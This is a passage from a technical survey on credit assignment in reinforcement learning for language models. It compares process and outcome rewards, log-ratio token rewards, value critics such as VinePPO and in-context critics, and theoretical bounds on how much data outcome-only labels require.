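Yuan and colleagues judge each solution in their best-of-N experiments by its lowest step reward, so their results come somewhat closer to testing whether low rewards mark the mistakes. Good selection suggests that wrong solutions tend to contain at least one step with a low reward. But selection would work equally well if the low reward fell on any other step, even a correct one after the mistake.

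Chen and colleagues show token scores for a pair of solutions to one GSM8K problem. Q-RM gives a low score to the wrong figure "$135" and a high one to the correct "0.05". The DPO version of the log-ratio model gives large rewards to line breaks and largely ignores the important numbers. A test of localisation would measure this kind of behaviour, but a few selected examples cannot show how common it is.

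DATC's experiments with positions are stronger evidence that it matters where credit is placed. But they still concern how strongly tokens affect the reward model's score, and a token can affect that score strongly without being the source of a mistake.

A reward model can also be useful in training without being the best at finding errors. Chen and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, which mark errors directly. A policy trained with PPO on this PRM's rewards peaked at 28.2% on MATH, while one trained on rewards from Q-RM, which learned only from pairs of whole solutions, peaked at 31.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models also learned from solutions by different language models.

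## Step-by-step prediction and token-level rewards compared

An incremental reward is a change in predicted success, while a log-ratio reward compares the probabilities that two language models give to a token. But their ideal versions measure closely related quantities, and most of the practical differences come from how developers estimate those quantities.

### The value inside a log-ratio

The link comes from the usual objective of RLHF, which favours high reward but charges the policy for departing from the reference model. Let $b$ be the price of departure, which is also the scale written as $\beta$ in the log-ratio reward. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

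$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each full response by $\exp(R/b)$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}.$$

Next-token probabilities follow by adding up full responses. Under $\pi^*$, all the responses that begin with prefix $p$ have a total probability of

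$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/b} \mid x, p\big]}{Z(x)},$$

where the average is over the reference model's continuations of $p$. The same formula gives the total for the longer prefix $pa$, which is $p$ followed by the token $a$. Dividing the total for $pa$ by the total for $p$ gives the probability of $a$ after $p$, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x, p) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, p)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/b} \mid x, pa\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/b} \mid x, p\big]}.$$

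Taking logarithms and multiplying by $b$ gives the ideal log-ratio reward for the token:

$$b \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, p)} = U(pa) - U(p), \qquad U(p) = b \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/b} \mid x, p\big].$$

The log-ratio reward is therefore also a change in the value of a prefix, but it uses an exponential average of the final reward instead of a plain average. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out this formula and explains that $U$ is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from the prefix, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the reference model.

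In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived a more general version, in which a token's log-ratio equals its own reward plus the change in $U$. When the only reward comes at the end, the changes in $U$ telescope, so the log-ratios sum to $R - U(x)$. Yuan and colleagues proved the same identity for their implicit PRM, with the trained model's own final score in place of $R$. The identity also holds for rewards other than 0 and 1, such as an essay score.

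### From plain changes to logarithmic ones

If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability $q$, then

$$U = b \ln\!\big[\,1 + q\,(e^{1/b} - 1)\,\big].$$

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, where the chance of success starts at 0.50 and the third step corrects a slip in the second.

| Step | Chance afterwards | Plain change | $b = 10$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.1$ |
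|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.018 |
| Makes a slip | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.110 |
| Corrects the slip | 0.75 | +0.55 | +0.55 | +0.53 | +0.132 |
| States the answer | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.029 |
| Total | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.069 |

At $b = 1$, the rewards are already close to the plain changes, and as $b$ grows, $U$ approaches $q$ itself. As $b$ shrinks, the term with $e^{1/b}$ dominates and $U$ approaches $1 + b \ln q$. The reward for a step is then about $b(\ln V_k - \ln V_{k-1})$, which is the logarithmic rule multiplied by $b$. At $b = 0.1$, the reward for the slip is −0.110, a tenth of the −1.099 under the logarithmic rule.

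A small $b$ means a small penalty for departing from the reference model, so the ideal policy can often reach successes that the reference model rarely reaches. At $b = 0.05$, $U$ is 0.77 for a prefix from which the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and 0.97 for one from which it succeeds 50% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used this $b$, although their scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

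For right-or-wrong rewards, $U$ always rises with $q$. With the same continuations, the plain and log-ratio rewards for a token therefore have the same sign and differ only in size. The log-ratio reward penalises risk, as the logarithmic rule does, but the penalty is small at $b = 1$. A step that moves the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability receives an average reward of −0.07, compared with −0.51 under the logarithmic rule.

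A different logarithm gives an exact link between success probabilities and token probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, use Bayes' rule to show that

$$\ln\frac{V_{t+1}}{1 - V_{t+1}} - \ln\frac{V_t}{1 - V_t} = \ln \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid \text{prefix, success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid \text{prefix, failure})}.$$

In the worked example, the slip lowers the odds of success sixfold, from 1.5 to 0.25. Among responses with that opening, the slip is therefore six times as common in those that end up wrong as in those that end up right. A perfect value predictor and a perfect pair of language models, one for successes and one for failures, would contain the same information about the slip.

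### Where the estimates part

The prefix value in an incremental reward is usually measured under the current policy, while $U$ is measured under the reference model. The reference model is normally frozen, so the target for $U$ stays fixed throughout training. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with PPO, where each policy update changes what the value network has to predict. But a fixed target can become outdated. If training teaches the policy to correct the slip four times in five, the slip no longer does much harm. The ideal log-ratio reward still penalises it heavily, because the reference model corrected it only one time in five.

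A value predictor is trained on the outcome label at every prefix, while ordinary log-ratio training constrains only the total for the response. The Bradley–Terry loss compares responses to the same prompt, so the term $U(x)$ cancels, but it does not cancel when each response is labeled right or wrong on its own. At $b = 1$, the ideal total for a correct response is 0.38 if the reference model solves the problem half the time and 0.98 if it solves it 1% of the time, yet the cross-entropy loss pushes both totals up in the same way.

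Zhou and colleagues learn $U$ with a separate predictor instead of a log-ratio model. To collect training data, a guided policy writes the first part of a response and the reference model finishes it. The predictor learns the distribution of final rewards. Their method computes $U$ from that distribution for any $b$ and uses it to steer the reference model without changing its weights. A 1-billion-parameter predictor could steer a 70-billion-parameter model.

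On GSM8K, this method was more accurate than controlled decoding, which uses the plain expected reward, and it stayed closer to the reference model. It also collects new data during training and uses a different loss, so the exponential average may not account for the whole improvement.

Errors also affect the two estimates differently. If a value predictor is 0.10 too high at one prefix, the credit for the step before it is 0.10 too high and the credit for the step after it is 0.10 too low. A log-ratio model can misplace credit by hundreds of tokens while its total remains correct. But value differences can be tiny. If a 1,000-token response raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, the average token contributes 0.0005, far below the error of any current predictor.

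### Training a log-ratio at every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods by how well they find the first mistake in a solution, which is a direct test of these scores. Razin and colleagues had changed how a model computes its reward while keeping the data and loss fixed, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the log-ratio and changed what it learns to predict. They trained their model, IPVRM, to predict the response's final label after each token from the average log-ratio of the tokens so far. Each prefix therefore gets a score for eventual success, as in the per-token scorer of Cobbe and colleagues.

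The table compares reward models trained from two base models. The best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics datasets and three sample sizes. The last two columns give scores on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in mathematical solutions.

| Reward model | Best-of-N, 0.6B | Best-of-N, 8B | Finding errors, 0.6B | Finding errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
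| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the methods are almost equal at choosing complete solutions, but the two ordinary log-ratio models are worse at finding errors. They learned to produce a usable total score but not to assign credit to the right parts of a solution. Q-RM nearly matches IPVRM at finding errors, although it learned from pairs of whole responses, so a model can learn useful local scores without labels on prefixes. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, IPVRM scored 34.0 at finding errors, compared with 27.3 for Q-RM.

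ProcessBench also formats its solutions differently from the reward models' training data, which had tagged steps. Some of the ordinary log-ratio models' errors may come from relying on the training format.

Another experiment found a trade-off between choosing solutions and finding errors. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, giving late prefixes more weight in training raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the error-finding score from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving early prefixes more weight lowered accuracy to 43.1% and raised the error-finding score to 40.1.

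Better local scores also helped in reinforcement learning. Adding IPVRM's credits to GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 33.5% to 36.3%, compared with 34.3% for the DPO version. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the gain over GRPO alone was only 0.1 points. On a small Llama model, the reward model's accuracy fell to near chance when its updates did not correct for an imbalance between right and wrong answers.

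For a candidate next token, IPVRM's value change is $\beta \log(\pi_\phi / \pi_{\text{old}})$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the current batch. The token's credit is again a log-ratio, so in this method the two families differ only in how they are trained. Gao and colleagues tested these changes on 2,500 candidate tokens, completing the response once after each. The prefix value predicted the result somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.64 where chance is 0.5. The value change from the single token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the result.

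Even exact values would score poorly on that check. If each token typically changes the chance of success by 0.02, the correlation between those changes and a single right-or-wrong result would be about 0.04. The test therefore does not show that IPVRM's changes are wrong, but it gives little reason to trust them for individual tokens.

### Why ordinary critics disappointed

In PPO, the value predictor is a second network called a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate such critics' predictions were on mathematical solutions. At each reasoning step, the researchers had the policy write 256 continuations and used the success rate as the true value. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this value at most 65% of the time. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix about as often as chance.

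The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed this. It measures a critic's fit to the final rewards, and the critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one. The critics' errors grew as the solutions progressed. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

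Their alternative, VinePPO, replaced the critic with nine fresh rollouts at each step, used the change in success rate as credit, and left the rest of PPO unchanged. Each round of training took up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. Using only one or three rollouts lowered accuracy. Zhang cautions that feeding a prefix back into the model as text may not exactly restore the state in which the model originally wrote it.

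Critics were still inaccurate when reasoning was longer. Wang and colleagues tested a PPO critic on an 8-billion-parameter model whose responses could reach 8,192 tokens. In one solution, the claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across the test, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end.

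One cause is that every prefix of a response has the same label and long prefixes seldom recur, so the critic gets little evidence that its value should change at a particular token. Manvi and colleagues point to missing information, because the critic has to infer, from one unfinished solution, both the correct answer and what the policy is likely to do next.

Other researchers blame the critic's design. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a network cannot express a good estimate in one numerical output, and proposes a critic that reasons in text before giving a value. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) hypothesizes that critics fail partly because their internal representation does not match how the policy uses earlier text. Under either explanation, the failures do not show that value learning is unsuitable for language models.

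Wang and colleagues changed the critic so that it produces one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. This follows the additive log-odds formula and resembles IPVRM's running total. With a fixed policy and the same loss, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic. That is still close to chance, yet average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9%.

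Better step credit probably explains only part of that gain. In the main experiments, each token's credit was the final reward minus the critic's current value estimate, so the critic had to estimate the value itself accurately as well as changes in it. The new critic's value estimates were better at every position tested.

### Showing the critic other attempts

Manvi and colleagues introduced in-context value learning, which gives the critic information that an ordinary one lacks. A critic is used only during training, so its input can include material that the policy will not have when it answers questions. Before scoring a response, this critic receives other responses to the same problem, each with its reward. Their average reward estimates the chance of success from the prompt, and their contents show which approaches the policy tends to take and how they turn out.

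The critic's input must not include the rest of the response it is scoring or that response's reward. If it did, the critic could predict the final reward at every token, and its values would never change. A critic trained with this flaw reached zero training error, but its predictions on new problems had no correlation with those of the proper critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic given only the problem and the current response, and 0.70 for one also given the correct answer, so the answer helps but does not replace information about how the policy behaves.

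In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 32 responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems, and an automatic check labelled each response right or wrong. The critic started from the same language model and learned to predict a response's label at every token. Its loss on new problems fell by about 10% each time the number of training responses doubled.

The researchers then tested its values at nine points in each of 16 responses, estimating the true value at each point from eight rollouts. The table shows the average squared error.

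| Critic | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other responses | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the middle, the ordinary critic's error is larger than the error from always guessing 0.5, which can't exceed 0.25. The new critic more than halved the error in every part, although the test is small and sampling noise from eight rollouts can by itself add as much as 0.03 to a squared error. In selected examples, the new critic's value also changed at sensible places, rising when the policy replaced the answer 1 with the correct answer, 1/2, and falling when the policy adopted a wrong formula.

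For reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the critic and trained the policy on 1,024 new responses. They varied $\lambda$, the weight on later changes in value. When $\lambda$ is 0, each token is credited only with its own change in value. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48% | 45.55% | 72.35% | 80.89% |
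| GRPO | 18.96% | 58.05% | 79.60% | 84.95% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.29% | 55.08% | 78.90% | 83.76% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.46% | 47.81% | 71.50% | 80.38% |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.56% | 57.42% | 79.75% | 83.53% |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.27% | 70.31% | 84.65% | 86.85% |

Relying wholly on value differences gave the best result on every benchmark when training used the in-context critic, but almost erased the benefit of training when it used an ordinary critic. Both critics learned from the same earlier responses, so this contrast is strong evidence that the quality of the values mattered. The comparison with GRPO is less fair because GRPO did not use those responses.

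At $\lambda = 0.99$, the better critic made little difference. Manvi and colleagues explain that with a high $\lambda$, training relies on the final reward and discards the fine detail in the values. This explanation is incomplete for long responses, because at $\lambda = 0.99$ the final reward has almost no weight for a token 1,000 positions earlier.

The study covers one small model, right-or-wrong rewards and mathematics. It tests a single round of adaptation, using values that the critic computed once. If training continued, the policy would change, so the critic would need new examples of the policy's behaviour and perhaps further training. Processing many long responses also takes a lot of memory.

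### Longer steps and selective trust

A critic can also succeed with less precise values if it judges larger pieces of text. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, which another language model graded from 0 to 7. The method, AC2, cuts an earlier response at a random point and has the policy write 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. The critic scores the end of each continuation, and each continuation's credit is its score minus the average of the 16. Most continuations stop before the proof is finished, so they need no grade.

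The policy also acts as the critic when prompted for a value between 0 and 1. The prompt includes an earlier successful proof if there is one. The software uses these values for a problem only after the policy has solved that problem at least once and the critic's recent error on it is low. Until then, the policy finishes every continuation and training uses the grades.

AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.50% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.57%. Both safeguards seem to matter. With steps of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.62% and then fell. In a simpler version of the method, trusting the critic on every problem gave 13.10% after 40 training steps, compared with 15.33% when each problem was checked separately. These checks require returning to the same problems many times, which may be impractical with a very large training set.

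### Costs and failures side by side

| Method | Labels needed | Extra computation | Dependence on current policy | Tasks tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout values (VinePPO) | A verdict on every rollout | Several continuations per step | Direct, since it writes the rollouts | Mathematics | Cost |
| Ordinary critic | One outcome per response | A second network | Must follow every update | Mathematics, programming, tool use | Misses changes between prefixes |
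| In-context critic | Outcomes for many responses per prompt | Reading those responses | Learns from samples of its behaviour | Mathematics | Untested as the policy keeps changing |
| Ordinary log-ratio | Outcomes or preferences | A reward model and usually a reference model | Indirect, through the choice of reference and training data | Mathematics, programming, agents | Correct total, misplaced credit |
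| Log-ratio trained on prefixes (IPVRM) | Right-or-wrong outcomes | As for the ordinary log-ratio | Needs balanced updates | Mathematics | Weak signal from single tokens |

None of these studies compares the two families directly on open-ended writing. Gao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, but only in mathematics. Wen and colleagues' graded proofs are the closest to free-form text, but that experiment has no token-level reward model. The Q-RM results on general instructions include no method based on changes in predicted success.

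## How much is lost when a sequence gets only one label

The experiments described so far compare outcome labels with step labels for particular models and tasks. Learning theory studies how many labelled responses any method would need, and how much that number grows when each response has one label instead of one per step. The increase ranges from a modest factor to an enormous one, depending on the assumptions.

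The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in a response, where a step may be a token, a line of reasoning or a tool call. Coverage describes how well the training data include what the new policy will do. For any choice in any situation, we can divide the probability that the new policy reaches that situation and makes that choice by the same probability for the policy that produced the data. If the new policy does something 20% of the time and the old one does it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. The coverage coefficient, $C$, is the largest such ratio, so a low $C$ means good coverage.

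### From one decision to many

When there is only one decision, as in ordinary classification, the outcome label is also the step label, so nothing is lost. The only limitation is that marking a guess wrong doesn't reveal the right class.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) extends this case to sequences. Its model picks each of $N$ tokens from $k$ options, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. A margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct token from the others. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that is given the correct responses makes at most about $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes, whatever the sequence length. A learner that samples responses at random and is told only whether each one is right or wrong may make about $k/\gamma^2$ mistakes on single decisions and $k^N/\gamma^2$ on sequences. With three options,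 the extra factor is 3 for one decision and about 3.5 billion for a sequence of twenty tokens.

A combination lock has the same arithmetic. Twenty wheels with three positions each have 3.5 billion settings, but if each wheel clicked when it was in the right position, 60 tries would always be enough to open the lock. A reward after each token is like a click, so the number of reward queries grows linearly with the length of the response and, at worst, linearly with $k$.

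A pretrained model starts out much better than random guessing. If it already gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, outcome rewards can bring the error on such prompts down to $\varepsilon$ with about $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ queries. The number of queries becomes exponential again only where $\alpha$ is close to chance. In the paper's experiment, outcome rewards failed to raise the probability of a correct response on prompts where it started near zero, and the overall error stopped falling. Process rewards did raise it, and the error kept falling.

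### Recovering step rewards from totals

Those results concern the search for a successful response. A developer may instead want to learn which steps were good from a fixed set of already scored responses. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that in this setting, one label per response can be nearly as useful as one label per step.

They assume that each response's score $R$ is the sum of hidden step rewards. Given $n$ scored responses, the method picks the reward function whose sums fit the scores best:

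$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i \Big)^2,$$

where $s_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of response $i$ and $a_h^i$ is the choice made there. The fitted rewards can then stand in for step labels in any algorithm that needs them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected score of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the score that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

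$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. For a given accuracy, doubling the horizon therefore takes eight times as many responses. The hidden constant is large (one step of the proof has a factor of 7,425), so the formula describes how the requirement grows and is no guide to actual sample sizes.

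The coverage coefficient $C$ here compares how often the two policies make each choice in a given situation, whereas simpler analyses need the ratio for whole sequences, which can be far larger. Suppose a response consists of 20 two-way choices, and the old policy made each at random with equal probability, while the new policy always makes the same ones. If the situation at each step is just the step number, the new policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, so $C = 2$. But it produces the whole sequence $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as often.

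Jia and colleagues can avoid it because different responses pass through the same situations. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same situation, and a response can then continue with C or D. The data contain A–C with a score of 0.7, B–C with 0.4 and B–D with 0.6. The score of A–D must then be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.9, even though no response in the data combines A with D. The individual rewards remain ambiguous, as they do in token-level reward models, but here the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect any response's total score, and so doesn't affect any policy's expected score.

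The theorem's main conditions are that the true step rewards are among the candidates, one fixed policy produced the responses independently, every total lies between 0 and 1, and the situations are Markov. Situations are Markov if the current one contains everything from the past that matters for later rewards. The trained policy is not known in advance, so the data must cover every policy that training might choose. A more cautious algorithm, which assumes the worst rewards consistent with the data, needs data that cover only the best policy.

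A similar bound holds for preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model, with an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and 110,000 for $V = 5$. When one response is far better than another, judges nearly always choose it, so their choices show little about how much better it is.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels, such as the one Lightman and colleagues measured, probably comes from the algorithms rather than from information missing in outcome labels. This conclusion depends entirely on coverage.

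### Why advantages are safe and Q-values are not

Developers who can run rollouts can also turn outcomes into step rewards by estimating each step's Q-value or advantage. The Q-value is the final reward expected after taking the step, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the prefix value before the step. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$ are valid step rewards. For responses written by a policy $\pi$, the sum of these advantages averages $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, where $J$ is a policy's expected true score. Since $J(\mu)$ is constant, the policy with the highest average total advantage also has the highest expected true score.

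Summed Q-values do not have this property. Suppose a grader scores two-step solutions from 0 to 1. After opening with a rough estimate, $\mu$ averages 0.6, and the best ending scores 0.7. After opening with an exact derivation, $\mu$ usually goes wrong and averages 0.1, but the best ending scores 1. $\mu$ produces the two openings equally often, so its overall average is 0.35.

| Opening, followed by its best ending | Q-values | Sum of Q-values | Advantages | Sum of advantages |
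|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 0.6, 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.25, +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Exact derivation | 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.25, +0.90 | +0.65 |

A policy trained to maximise the sum of Q-values would choose the estimate and lose 0.3 of the possible score. Each Q-value includes all the reward still to come, so the sum counts the same expected reward at every step and favours responses that look promising early. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that makes this mistake loses at least a third of a point on the same scale. Their warning applies to methods that use rollout success rates directly as step rewards, but not to Q-RM, whose token scores are never summed into a return.

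For text, the advantage is the incremental reward, so the result supports rewarding the signed change in predicted success. It also allows the predictions to refer to an older or weaker policy. The predictions must be accurate, though, because errors add up over the steps. The loss is bounded by $2H\sqrt{C\,e}$ plus any shortfall from training itself, where $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ measures coverage, and $e$ is the average squared error of the estimated advantages. With 100 steps and perfect coverage ($C = 1$), a typical error of 0.01 gives a bound of 2, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require errors under 0.0005.

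### The cost when rewards add up

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome labels require. Each step reward now lies between 0 and 1, so totals range up to $H$. Their algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total using about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ responses, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they conclude that having only a single label unavoidably increases the data needed by a factor of $H$, which is a hundredfold increase for 100 steps.

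The hard case is a chain of $H$ steps with two choices at each and no uncertainty about what follows. The number of responses it requires can be roughly calculated. To learn which choice is better at one step, a learner compares the average label of the responses that made each choice. Labels can vary by about $H$, so with $n$ responses the comparison has an error of about $H/\sqrt{n}$. If the learner makes a mistake of that size at every step, it loses about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ in total, and keeping that loss to $\varepsilon$ takes about $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$ responses. A label on the step itself would vary by only about 1, because it would not carry the noise from the other steps.

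The two papers use different scales. Dividing Ren and Xie's totals by $H$ to fit the range from 0 to 1 gives a requirement of $H^2 C/\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than the $H^3 C/\varepsilon^2$ implied by Jia and colleagues' bound. With preference labels, the leading rate is the same, multiplied by constants that depend on how reliably judges prefer the better response.

### When every step has to succeed

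One false step makes a proof invalid, even if every other step is correct. In such tasks the outcome is the product of the step results, each 1 or 0, rather than their sum. Ren and Xie show that the favourable result then no longer holds, and any method may need on the order of $2^H$ responses, even if $C$ is at most 2 and every step has a predictable effect.

The simplest case is a hidden code of $H$ two-way choices, with data from a policy that guessed at random. Nearly every response fails, and any step could have caused the failure. Ren and Xie's lower bound on the expected loss is $\tfrac14(1 - n\,2^{1-H})$. For 20 steps and 100,000 labelled responses, this is still 0.20, where the best policy scores 1. If someone marked each step, a single response would reveal the entire code, because when one of two choices is wrong, the other must be right.

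Language models seldom guess at random, and the chance that a whole sequence is correct depends heavily on their accuracy per step. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of 100 steps with 99% accuracy at each. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only about 37% of the time. The table extends the example to other accuracies, assuming that errors are independent and that no later step repairs them.

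| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed | Responses per success |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 169 |
| 90% | 0.003% | about 38,000 |
| 50% | 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

At 99%, outcome labels work well. If one step is a choice between a sound move and one that makes success impossible, the sound move leads to success 37% of the time, so a few dozen responses are enough to tell the two apart. At 90%, a learner would need tens of thousands of responses for each success. The middle column is the $\alpha$ of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, except that they assume only one response is correct.

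Step labels do not remove the problem if training adds them up, because a policy can earn 99 points out of 100 for a response that fails. Rewarding only complete success can make the gradient much smaller. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient of the chance of complete success over $H$ steps is $p^{H-1}$ times the gradient of the expected number of correct steps. That factor is 0.006 for 100 steps that each succeed 95% of the time. Emadi suggests starting with the count of correct steps and shifting towards complete success as the policy improves, but does not test this schedule.

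Emadi checked 50 solutions to GSM8K problems and found eight that had a wrong final answer even though at least 80% of their steps were marked correct. In six of the eight, every step was marked correct. The automatic checker tested only whether the calculations were consistent, so it missed errors in setting up the problem or in reading off the answer. Those six cases therefore point more to a weak step checker than to a flaw in adding up accurate step labels.

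Many other ways to combine steps fall between sums and products. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that identify manageable cases. One is large if different step rewards would produce almost the same outcomes, as when nearly every response fails. The other is large if the differences vanish as the algorithm calculates values from one step to the next, and it always equals 1 for sums. If both are moderate, and the combining rule is known and works through the response one step at a time, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the horizon.

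### How far back an outcome label reaches

Emadi's main result concerns early steps, whose effects later steps may blur. The analysis groups texts by meaning, so that "therefore x = 5" and "thus x equals 5" count as the same. It then compares the hypothesis that step $t$ was sound with the hypothesis that it was flawed, using $\chi^2$-divergence to measure how much the distribution of meanings differs between them. The divergence immediately after the step is written $\Delta^2$. The number of samples needed to tell the hypotheses apart is roughly one divided by the divergence.

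The key assumption is contraction: each further step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the divergence, with $\eta$ below 1. By the end, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains. With $n$ outcome labels, a learner can therefore judge only steps within about

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end. Emadi calls this the critical horizon. For a million labels and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. More data help very little, since doubling the number of labels adds 6.6 steps in the first case and about two in the second.

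In one of Emadi's examples, a text can be "on track", have a "minor error" or have a "fatal error". Text that is on track has a 0.7 probability of still being on track after the next step, while text with a fatal error has a 0.1 probability of getting back on track. The difference between these probabilities is 60 percentage points after one step, 36 after two and 0.6 after ten. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take tens of thousands of labels.

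Intermediate checks restore the signal, because the effect of each step then has to be traced only as far as the next check. If all steps blur the signal equally, even spacing is best. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the response to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially.

All of this depends on $\eta$, which Emadi did not measure in text from a language model. The tests of signal decay used artificial chains with $\eta$ set in advance, and the results matched the formula, as expected. With $\eta = 0.99$, the million labels above would reach back about 1,150 steps.

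The GSM8K experiments also found a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same problem, and 16 attempts reduced the variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones would have. Emadi infers that extra attempts soon stop helping. But differences in difficulty between problems are enough to make outcomes correlate across a set of problems. Separate samples from one fixed prefix, as in VinePPO, are independent given that prefix, so this correlation does not limit how accurately they can estimate its value.

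Emadi also suggests that signal decay explains why some critics give nearly constant predictions. It can't be the whole explanation, because the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested became less accurate towards the end of a solution, where the signal should be strongest. Where the signal has faded, the step barely affects the current policy's chance of success, so its correct incremental reward is close to zero.

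### Whether the results conflict

Jia and colleagues find outcome labels nearly as good as step labels, while Ren and Xie find them exponentially worse when the reward is a product, even with equally good coverage. Both can be right because the first theorem assumes the reward is a sum. A product can be rewritten as a sum by giving the whole reward at the last step and including in each situation a record of whether every earlier step succeeded. The first theorem then applies, but coverage becomes much worse. In the 20-step code, random guessing gets every step right about once in a million responses, while the best policy does so every time. So $C$ rises from 2 to about a million, and the problem is hard under both theorems.

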